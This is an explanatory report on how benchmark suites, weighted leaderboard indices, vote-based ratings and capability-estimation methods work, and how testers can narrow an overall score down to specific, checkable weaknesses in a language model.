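# Using benchmark suites to find a language model's weaknesses: what leaderboards show and what they miss

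## What benchmark suites are and why a search for weaknesses starts with them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a method of scoring the answers, that people use to compare AI models. This report covers language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They take in text and produce text or computer code, and with the right tools they can also act on a computer. As in a standardised exam, every model gets the same questions under the same rules and receives a numerical score. A suite is a group of benchmarks run together to cover several abilities, such as coding, science and office work.

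Developers run benchmark suites to learn what to fix in the next version of a model, and companies look at the results before they buy one. Both want to know where the model will fail, but the score alone rarely shows this because of how it is produced.

### From one question to a score

The smallest unit of a benchmark suite is the item, which is one question or task with its scoring rule. For example, an item might be "A night train leaves at 22:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When does it arrive, on the 24-hour clock?" The item's writer stores the correct answer, 01:15, with the question.

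Testing software sends the question to the model, usually with a few lines of instructions on how to format the answer, and records the reply. If the model replies that the train gets in at 1:15 a.m., its arithmetic is right, but whether it earns the point depends on the scoring rule.

Exact-match scoring compares the reply with the stored answer character by character. A model that replies "1:15 a.m." gets zero if the stored answer is "01:15". That seems fair if the benchmark measures how well models follow instructions, but unfair if it measures arithmetic.

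A model judge would probably award the point. With this method, the tester asks another language model whether the reply means the same as the stored answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes the results, uses it to score HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard exam questions with free-form answers. For longer work, the judge gets a rubric, a list of criteria that the answer must meet.

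Unit tests are suited to grading code. For example, if an item asks for a program that computes arrival times, the testing software runs the program on prepared journeys and checks the results. In Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that a model carries out at the command line, a task counts as passed only if all its tests pass.

Human voting can rank models without correct answers. A person sees two replies to the same prompt, without the models' names, and picks the better one. A formula such as Elo, which comes from chess, then turns the votes into ratings. The public site Arena ranks models this way. Artificial Analysis does the same for simulated business projects, but uses models as judges instead of people.

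A benchmark's scoring rules reflect decisions about what matters. AutomationBench-AA, a benchmark of 657 office workflows, scores each task by the percentage of objectives the model completed, or zero if the model broke a guardrail, meaning a condition that was met at the start and had to stay met. Suppose one model completes half the objectives in every task and never breaks a guardrail, while another completes every objective but breaks a guardrail in half the tasks. Both score 50, but they need different fixes.

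Automatic scoring also introduces errors. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to check a judge model's verdicts against human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead testers to measure what a machine can easily mark instead of what they set out to measure.

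The last step is the average. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write it as an error:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* a question, *y* its correct answer, *n* the number of questions and ℓ the penalty for each reply. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of wrong answers, and the usual percentage score is the share of right ones. A model with 61 right answers out of 100 has an error of 0.39 and a score of 61%. Some testers ask each question several times and average over all the attempts.

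Strictly, the score of 61 describes only the 100 questions in the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that must hold before anyone can treat it as an estimate for new questions of the same kind: the test items must be independent of the model (so it cannot have trained on them), they must be independent samples from one population of questions, and there must be enough of them. If a model trained on much of the internet, an outsider can hardly check whether the test items were in its training data.

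### Suites, harnesses, leaderboards, and who runs them

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026) is a weighted average of scores from a suite of nine benchmarks in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. It is a composite index, meaning one number that combines scores from several benchmarks. A leaderboard is a published table that ranks models by such scores.

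A subscore is the score on one part of a benchmark or suite, and it can be more informative than the total for finding a model's weaknesses. On HLE-Diamond, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Both models scored 78% on the reasoning half, so the whole gap comes from the knowledge half, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%.

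The harness is the software, prompts, tools and settings through which a tester runs a model. It often has several layers. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of science tasks for AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps), runs its individual benchmarks with Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It adds its own toolkit on top of Inspect to define the suite, report results and keep the leaderboard.

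Every benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness used to run it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort. The effort setting limits how much a model reasons before answering. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports drastic differences in cost and accuracy between scaffolds, the part of a harness that gives an agent its tools and runs it step by step.

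Model developers run benchmarks and publish the scores when they release a model. They know best how to set the model up, but they also have the most to gain from a high score. Independent testers include companies like Artificial Analysis and government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Academic groups build many of the benchmarks and run some of the comparisons, but the cost is pushing them out. *The Price of Progress* (2025) links the rise of private testing firms to costs that independent and academic groups cannot afford. One group spent $5,000 testing a single model, GPT-4, on long documents.

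### Why the search starts here

A benchmark suite runs unattended, so it needs few people, while the other ways of finding weaknesses need many more. An expert assessment takes specialists in each field, and a human uplift study requires recruiting people and comparing how they do with and without the model. Needing few people is much of the reason NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement from the US standards agency, describes such tests as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

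The cost of running a benchmark suite depends on the kind of item. Questions with short answers cost little, but an agent working through a long task can be expensive. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, one evaluation cost $13 on average on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive one, where the team skipped one model because it expected to pay about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. A single pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, costs several hundred dollars according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and a developer may want dozens of passes. Suites are still the cheapest way to get a broad look at a model, but rerunning all of them can be expensive.

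The tests are also repeatable because the items stay the same, so a tester can give last month's model and this month's the same exam. A model's replies can still vary between runs, even with the randomness setting at zero, so careful testers run each item more than once.

Benchmark results can be compared across models if the harness is the same. A score of 61 means little until you know that similar models score 80. These comparisons are probably the most reliable information a benchmark provides, because rankings carry over to new datasets much better than the scores themselves, as Moritz Hardt argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

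### Built to rank

Benchmarks are good at comparing systems because they were developed for that purpose. In the early decades of AI, researchers promised translation and object recognition within a few years and did not deliver. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded much of the work, could not tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, it settled on a common format: a concrete problem, public data to build on, and a final test on data the builders had not seen. DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the best AI systems could not beat plain statistical methods, and according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), this helped bring on a long shortage of AI funding. Such results were enough for DARPA as a funder, since it did not need to know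 which words the systems had misheard.

Someone who has to repair a model needs to know which abilities it lacks, and some researchers tried early on to write tests that would help find them. GLUE, a 2018 suite of language-understanding tasks, included a hand-written diagnostic set with items labelled by the language feature they tested, such as double negation. CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, adapted a method from software testing. Its users list the abilities a model should have, then write many small test cases for each. For example, a test might swap one person's name for another in a film review, which should not change whether the model classifies the review as favourable.

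Most benchmarks did not follow them. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) still starts from the complaint that standard benchmarks report aggregate accuracy, while practitioners need to know which capabilities a model lacks. Even a low score on a well-chosen topic doesn't show why the model failed. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong answer on a reasoning test may come from formatting, a calculation slip or a fault in the dataset. On the night train question, the model might write "1:15 a.m." in the wrong format, add the minutes incorrectly, or give the right answer when the stored answer contains a typo, and the results file would show a zero in each case.

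### What a useful finding looks like

Here are two statements about the same invented model:

- It scores 61 on a benchmark of travel arithmetic.
- Asked in English, without tools and at its default settings, it gives the wrong arrival time for 27 of 40 journeys that cross midnight, and for 3 of 40 similar journeys that end on the same day.

The second has the form a search should aim for: *fails on X, under conditions Y, at rate Z*. X has to be narrow enough that someone else could write new items of the same kind. Y includes the harness, because a model that fails without tools may do well with a calculator. Z needs a count and a comparison. With 27 failures in 40, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the true failure rate is plausibly between 53% and 82%. Even the low end of that wide range is far above the 8% for same-day journeys, which points to crossing midnight as the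 problem.

A statement like this is also useful because anyone can check whether it is wrong by testing the model on 40 more overnight journeys. A developer who reads it knows what to work on, a railway knows not to use the model for its night timetable, and a company that wants help with contracts can ignore the weakness. They could learn only the model's rank on that test from a score of 61.

To back up such a finding, the tester needs more than averages. The International Network says summary statistics are useful for headline comparisons but insufficient on their own, and asks testers to keep a full record of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, provider and settings.

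### The order of work

Getting from the first kind of statement to the second takes roughly these steps:

1. **Read the total.** See where the model stands overall, and what went into the number.
2. **Narrow down.** Use subscores, then specialised suites (suites that test one kind of ability or behaviour in detail), until the trouble sits in one kind of item.
3. **Test the low scores.** Find out whether the harness, the prompt or a faulty item caused the failures.
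4. **Test the high scores.** Find out whether the model had met the answers before, or whether its developer had trained it for that benchmark in particular.
5. **Find the cause.** Read individual answers and sort the errors.
6. **Compare with real use.** Check that the weakness also appears in the work people will give the model.
7. **Decide, and re-test on fresh items.** Choose or repair the model, then measure it on questions that played no part in the decision.

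In practice, testers go back to earlier steps. Reading the answers in step 5 often reveals a scoring fault that they should have caught in step 3, and fixing it changes the totals. But the tester has to set aside fresh items for the final test before reading the first score, because once an item has influenced a choice of prompt or model, a good result on it is only weak evidence of the model's ability.

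## Reading an overall score: how leaderboard totals are built and what they can show

A leaderboard total is usually a weighted average of test scores, a rating computed from people's votes, or an estimate of the general ability that best explains a model's scores on many benchmarks. Each calculation discards different information, so anyone looking for weaknesses needs to know which one produced the total.

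### Weighted averages

The simplest composite index is a weighted average. Whoever compiles it multiplies each benchmark score by a weight and adds up the results:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s_i$$

Here *T* is the total, *s<sub>i</sub>* the score on benchmark *i*, *w<sub>i</sub>* the weight of that benchmark and *k* the number of benchmarks. The weights add up to 1.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the weights for version 5 of the company's Intelligence Index, which came out in October 2026. Four categories count for a quarter each:

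| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from business projects lasting several weeks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs at the command line | 10% |
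| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks at the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Declining to answer instead of guessing wrong | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard exam questions | 10% |

A large gap on one benchmark can become a small gap in the overall score if that benchmark has a low weight. The knowledge half of HLE-Diamond carries 5% of the index, so the 8-point gap there between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moves the total by only 0.4 points, which is easy to miss on a leaderboard.

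How each test is scaled also affects the total. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo-type rating, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,500 becomes a score of 50 out of 100. Because the test has a 15% weight in the index, a lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would count double, even though the published weight would still be 15%.

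Scoring rules can have a bigger effect than that. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks and 1,275 grading criteria, or about 13 per task, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of its task's criteria. A model that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 51% of its attempts (0.95 to the power of 13). Its index score would be 51, while an average over the criteria would give 95. For CritPt, the company dropped the 30 problems out of 70 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 would score 71 on the full set but 50 on the remaining problems.

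A 50 on one test and a 50 on another may mean very different things, which makes it hard to read a model's strengths and weaknesses directly from its subscores. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, breaks the index down by category. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. Science is its lowest score, but the science tests may be harder for every model, and 13.0 could be normal for a model at this level. To find out whether science is a weakness, a tester has to know what similar models score in it.

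Totals from different versions of an index are not comparable either. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 in August, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 63. Under version 5, the later Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort. The company had replaced several tests between the two versions, so the two scores don't show which model is better.

The weights are a judgement about what matters, and Artificial Analysis sets them differently for different readers. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives AA-Briefcase 30% of the finance and accounting index and business questions from AA-Omniscience 25%.

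### A 2-point lead with a 25-point deficit inside it

Here is an invented example with five tests of equal weight. Model A averages 62 and model B averages 60.

| Test | Model A | Model B | A minus B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 70 | +10 | +2 |
| Mathematics | 70 | 65 | +5 | +1 |
| Science | 75 | 60 | +15 | +3 |
| Office tasks | 60 | 55 | +5 | +1 |
| Long documents | 25 | 50 | −25 | −5 |
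| **Mean** | **62** | **60** | **+2** | **+2** |

The last column comes from multiplying each difference by its weight, here 0.2:

$$T_A - T_B = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,(s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}) = 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 - 5 = 2$$

Model A gains 7 points over Model B from its four leads and loses 5 on long documents, so A ranks higher on the leaderboard. But a law firm that picked A for reading contracts would get a model that scores half as well as B on long documents, the one test the firm cares about.

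The ranking is also fragile. If the weight of the long-document test rises from 20% to 26%, and the other four tests share the rest equally, model B moves ahead. B also leads, by 59.6 to 57.5, if the total is a geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five scores). In a plain average, each extra point in coding offsets a missing point on long documents, while a geometric mean makes a very low score harder to offset. Neither is the one correct way to average. But if a small change in how the total is calculated reverses the order of two models, the total can't show which is better.

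With any weighted index, it is worth calculating how much each component contributes before considering the total. This takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet if the compiler publishes the subscores.

### Ratings from votes

Arena has no correct answers to average, only votes on pairs of replies, so it estimates a rating for each model with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. On the scale that Arena uses, the chance that model A wins a vote against model B is

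$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>* are the ratings. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or 91%.

Software finds the ratings by searching for the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. The site's methods paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), explains that the site switched from Elo ratings to Bradley-Terry because Bradley-Terry is better for statistical estimation. The site also weights the votes so that the pairs of models it shows often do not dominate the result. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

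Models at the top are closer in rating than their ranks suggest. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces the site's ranking code, has a sample table of older models in which the first is rated 1,124 and the tenth 1,061. Under the rating formula, the first would win about 59 votes in 100 against the tenth. Arena now prints a "rank spread" next to each rank, showing the best and worst places the model could hold given the uncertainty in the ratings.

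For someone looking for weaknesses, the bigger limitation is that the formula places all models on a single scale. If A wins 57 votes in 100 against B, and B wins 57 in 100 against C, the formula implies that A will win about 64 in 100 against C. But people who ask legal questions might prefer C to A, while programmers strongly prefer A. A single rating cannot show this difference, and the compromise it produces describes neither group.

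An overall rating can also hide a model's weakness in particular languages. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena comparisons of 52 models in 116 languages. Nearly two-thirds of the decisive votes cancelled out, meaning that for each vote preferring one model of a pair, another preferred its rival. This alone is weak evidence, because evenly matched models produce many opposite votes and Arena deliberately pairs models of similar strength. The stronger evidence is that when the votes were split by language, people who wrote in the same language agreed much more, and the gaps between ratings became far wider than in random groups of votes. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, ranked last for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. A group needed only 50 votes to enter the analysis,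 so a last place in one small group could be chance, but it is a reason to test Grok-4 in Arabic that the overall rating didn't provide. English made up 77% of the conversations in the early data that Chiang and colleagues describe, so a model can do badly in many other languages without lowering its overall rating much.

Moondra and colleagues also report that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena's site in early May 2026. They put the leader's chance of beating the fiftieth model at 53%. The standard formula gives 57% for that gap, which is still close to even.

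Votes also depend on both the content and the style of a reply. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for length, headings, bold text and lists. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began to correct one type of comparison for voters' tendency to favour the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Developers can also influence the ratings by testing variants in private and publishing selected scores, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents.

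### One general ability, estimated from many benchmarks

A weighted average needs a score for every model on every test, but developers run different tests, and old tests become too easy to separate new models. The research group Epoch AI deals with this through item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The group's Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

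The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark on one common scale, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Benchmarks also differ in slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual form of such a model, the expected score is

$$\hat{s}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of model *m*, *D<sub>b</sub>* the difficulty of benchmark *b* and *α<sub>b</sub>* its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Software picks the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the published scores together. If two models never took the same test, other models that took both tests connect them.

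The overall scores have no natural unit and no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It also warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very good in its own field.

Combining 41 benchmarks into one number makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and they do. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a fairly good predictor of its rank in coding.

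The correlations are well below 1, though, and a model's weaknesses show up in the part of its scores that general ability doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removed general ability from the scores and looked for a pattern in what was left. The main pattern was related to which company made the model.

### How two numbers predict most of a scorecard

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested how far this redundancy goes. They collected public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs (23.3%) had a published score.

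The table turned out to be effectively rank 2, a term from linear algebra. It means that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark are enough to reproduce the scores approximately. Leaving aside constant terms,

$$\ln\frac{s_{mb}}{1 - s_{mb}} \approx u_{m1} v_{b1} + u_{m2} v_{b2}$$

The left side is the score on a stretched scale (the logit), where going from 98% to 99% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 51%. The two *u* values describe the model, and the two *v* values show how much the benchmark score depends on each *u*.

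Two checks support the claim. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some known scores and tried to recover them using different numbers of factors, and two factors gave the smallest error. In the largest blocks of the table with no missing scores, two factors also explained more than 90% of the variation between models.

Their prediction method, BenchPress, starts with rough guesses for the model and benchmark values. It holds the benchmark values fixed and solves for the model values, then does the reverse, and repeats until the values stop changing much. It can then predict every missing score. Half of its predictions for hidden scores were within 4.6 points of the actual score. The median error was 3.93 points when the input was just five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions), MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects), Codeforces (programming contests) and ARC-AGI-1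 (visual puzzles). In a harder test on 27 models released after the scores it had learned from, the median error was 4.83 points with five known scores per model.

The table records how models differ from each other, so it can't show that they have only two abilities. Companies train their models on similar data with similar methods. If every new model improves in chemistry and law at the same pace, one number predicts both scores, even though the two subjects require different knowledge. The prediction for law would fail for a model trained only on chemistry.

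BenchPress predicts less accurately when it has few scores for the model or the benchmark, when the table contains no similar models or related benchmarks, and when the scores it learned from are old. The worst case would be a newly released model from an unfamiliar company on a new type of test. The underlying scores are also inconsistent because they come from different companies with different harnesses. A change of harness alone can shift a score by more than 5 points, which is as large as the typical prediction error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore attach a 90% interval to each prediction.

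A more basic problem is that a predicted score can never reveal an unexpected weakness, however accurate BenchPress is on average. BenchPress fills a gap with the score that a model of this general kind would normally get, and a weakness is a result below that. A tester who saves money by predicting the rest of the scorecard has therefore assumed that the model has no surprises in it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise say that their results do not make any benchmark unnecessary, since running it can still show where a model fails.

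### Using the prediction to find candidate weaknesses

The same prediction becomes useful once the tester runs the benchmark as well. The difference between the actual and the predicted score is called the residual:

$$r_{mb} = s_{mb} - \hat{s}_{mb}$$

Suppose a model has a general capability of 150 on Epoch AI's scale, and a benchmark of legal questions has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.09. The formula gives an expected score of 71%. If the model scores 58%, the residual is −13 percentage points, and the model performs on legal questions like one with a capability of about 144. Law is therefore a possible weakness.

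The whole procedure takes five steps:

1. Collect scores for the model and for as many others as possible, with the same harness if the budget allows.
2. For each benchmark, estimate every model's general ability from the *other* benchmarks.
3. Fit a curve of the benchmark score against general ability. Away from the top and bottom of the scale a straight line will do, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, assumes that scores rise roughly in line with capability until a test becomes too easy or too hard.
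4. Read off the model's predicted score and subtract it from the actual one.
5. Compare the residual with the residuals of other models on the same benchmark.

Step 2 stops a weakness from lowering the model's own expected score. In the example with five equal weights, model A averages 62 overall but 71 without the long-document test, well above B's 62.5 on the same four tests. A should therefore have beaten B on long documents too. Instead it scored 25, which is 25 points behind B and even further below its own expected score.

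In step 5, the tester checks whether −13 is unusual. A miss of 13 stands out if most models land within 5 points of the curve, as the BenchPress errors suggest is common, but not if misses of 12 are normal on this benchmark. A negative residual is also more convincing when related tests show one too. A model that falls short on legal questions, contract review and case summaries probably has a problem with law, whereas a single bad result may come from the harness or a handful of faulty items.

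Which scores count as surprising depends on the prediction they are compared with. If the prediction uses only one general ability, a company's usual profile shows up in the residuals, so a whole family of models may look weak in the same place. A two-factor prediction accounts for some of that pattern and leaves what is unusual about the individual model. A buyer probably wants the one-factor version, because a weakness matters even if the whole family shares it. A developer comparing this month's model with its relatives may learn more from two factors.

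Both versions of the method measure a model against other models, so they miss weaknesses that all the models share. If every model fails at train journeys that cross midnight, the fitted curve predicts failure, and a new model that fails as predicted has a residual of zero. The tester therefore has to read the actual scores alongside the residuals and judge whether the normal result is good enough for the job.

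### Uneven performance inside a single benchmark

Each benchmark score is an average over items, so it can hide uneven performance just as an overall score can. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a measure called HARMONY, which runs from 0 to 1, for how evenly a model performs across the topics in a benchmark.

Their method first sorts the items into topics. It uses no subject labels for this, and groups items for which the model gives similar probabilities to the possible answers. Then it compares the accuracy *a<sub>i</sub>* on each topic with the overall accuracy *μ*:

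$$K_i = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^{2}\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i K_i}{\sum_j w_j K_j}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the topic's share of the items and *k* is the number of topics. The value *b* sets how far a topic's accuracy can be from the average and still count as close, and it depends on how spread out the topic accuracies are. A topic far from the average gets a *K<sub>i</sub>* near 0 and contributes almost nothing to the calculation. The last formula, an entropy, measures how many topics still contribute and how evenly they share the weight.

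Consider a model that answers 146 out of 200 questions correctly on each of two invented science tests:

| Topic | Lopsided test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 119 of 140 (85%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Physics | 8 of 20 (40%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Chemistry | 9 of 20 (45%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Geography | 10 of 20 (50%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| **Score** | **73%** | **73%** |
| **HARMONY** | **0.00** | **0.93** |

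On the balanced test, the model's accuracy is close to 73% in every topic, but on the lopsided test no topic is near 73%. The lopsided test's score mostly reflects biology, so a model that knew less biology but far more physics would rank lower. A low HARMONY value is a sign that the average may depend on one or two topics, so the tester should look at the topic scores before comparing models.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues found this on real benchmarks when they applied the measure to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, items on biological concepts outweighed those on physics, chemistry and geography. They also removed items that were near-duplicates for the model, removing more where HARMONY was low. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY but changed significantly on those with low HARMONY, which suggests that the original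 scores on the latter depended heavily on the mix of questions. Bigger models weren't always more even. HARMONY fell with size in the Qwen and Llama families and rose in Gemma and OLMo.

A high HARMONY value is weaker evidence that a model performs evenly across topics than a low value is that it doesn't. Suppose a biology test has equal numbers of questions on microbiology and plants, and a model gets 90% on microbes and 50% on plants. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use these numbers to show how an average can mislead. But if those are the only two topics, their formula gives a HARMONY of exactly 1, because both scores are equally far from the average of 70%. The measure is good at catching a benchmark that one large topic dominates, but it can miss a model that is excellent at one half of a test and poor at the other.

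The sorting step can also be hard to apply to closed models, because it needs the model's probabilities for its answers, which companies often do not provide in full. A tester can instead use the benchmark's own topic labels and list the accuracy and number of items for each. That list is more useful for finding a weakness than HARMONY itself, since a single number does not show which topic is weak.

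### What to decide from a total

A total can place a model roughly. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 and Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on the same version of the Intelligence Index. They differ widely in ability for most work, and no sensible change of weights is likely to reverse their order. If one model leads on every benchmark, no weights can put the other ahead. If the leads are mixed, the tester can work out how far a weight has to move before the order changes, as with the 26% for models A and B.

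Totals are useful for making a shortlist. Someone with 80 available models and time to test five can rule out most of them on the total alone, as long as the cut-off is generous, because a model 2 points below it may be better for the job and the difference may be noise. Specialised models need a separate look, since a model that does one thing very well is likely to have a low total.

An overall score doesn't show which ability a model lacks or why two models score differently. Raschka points out that training data, tools and reasoning settings can all affect the index, as can the model's design. The score also covers only what its compiler chose to include. The Intelligence Index consists mainly of English text, and Artificial Analysis tests 16 languages, including Swahili, Bangla and Yoruba, in a separate index that doesn't count towards the total. A company that wants a model to answer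 customers in Swahili learns very little from the main ranking and should start with the Swahili scores.

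## Using specialised suites to narrow down where a model fails

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, looked like a modest improvement on GPT-6.1 Sol, gaining 2 points on the Intelligence Index to reach 57. But it lost 3 points on a separate index for coding agents. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to one benchmark, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, where the score fell by 14 points and the new model omitted key facts from its answers more often than the old one.

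The drop grew as the test narrowed, because each broader average had diluted it. But the finding rests on one benchmark, whose format, grading or choice of questions could have produced the drop. To confirm the weakness, a tester would need to look for it on a different benchmark.

### From a suspicious total to a narrower test

The procedure is to choose an ability, find two suites that test it in different ways, run the model and a comparison model on both, and see whether the results agree. The invented model A from the previous section, which scored 25 on long documents against model B's 50, is a good test case.

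"Long documents" only describes the input. Model A might fail to find the right passage, find two passages but fail to combine them, or lose track of the instructions by page 200. The tester has to pick one of these and describe it as an ability, such as "combines facts from different parts of a long file". Otherwise the search will return any suite with "long" in its name, whichever ability it tests.

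Some leaderboards split their totals into fields, which helps a tester start narrowing down where a model fails. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A tester can then search software engineering for weaknesses, but that field covers many abilities, and the tester still has to choose one.

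Two suites used to check the same ability should otherwise have as little in common as possible. Artificial Analysis runs MLCR-AA, a set of 60 questions about long, fragmented medical records. An answer passes only if at least two of three judge models find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. The company's AA-LCR suite uses general documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). If model A does badly on both, medicine is probably not the cause. Two sets of multiple-choice questions about company reports would be a worse pair, because any fault in the format would affect both and make their results agree for the wrong reason.

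Comparing the model with a second one shows how hard the suites are. The second model should have a similar total score and run in the same harness. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the Coding Agent Index, but each model ran in its own company's coding tool, so the gap may come from the tools as much as from the models.

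Comparing a model with one that has a much lower total can be even more revealing, because if the weaker model does better on a particular test, general ability can't be the explanation. Gemini 4 Carbon led the Intelligence Index in late October 2026 with 59 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. But on AA-Briefcase, the test of long business projects, Kimi scored 1,678 rating points and Gemini scored 1,609.

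Here are invented results for models A and B, with a third test of short documents as a control:

| Test | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long company reports, short exact answers (100 questions) | 41% | 63% | −22 |
| Long medical records, written answers (60 questions) | 22% | 40% | −18 |
| Short documents, written answers (60 questions) | 70% | 67% | +3 |

The comparison depends on the gaps between the models, which are similar on the two long-document tests even though the scores are far apart. Each gap is uncertain on its own, with a standard error of 7 points for the company reports and 8 for the medical records. The average gap is −20 points, with a standard error of about 5, and chance would rarely produce an average that large. The control shows that A has no general trouble with reading or written answers.

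If the gap on medical records had been close to zero, the long-document explanation would be in doubt. The tester would then look for something that only the first suite requires, such as reading tables or answering in an exact format.

If a model trails a similar model by about the same amount on two suites, that is stronger evidence that both suites expose the same weakness than if its raw scores on them are similar. Two numbers per model are enough to predict most of its benchmark scores, and subtracting the similar model's scores removes most of that effect.

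### Separating not knowing from guessing

If a model seems to make things up, an ordinary knowledge test can't confirm it, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. AA-Omniscience scores them differently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and business. The current version has 3,000 questions, after Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy or that it had made public, and revised ambiguous or faulty ones.

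Each reply counts as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$h = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

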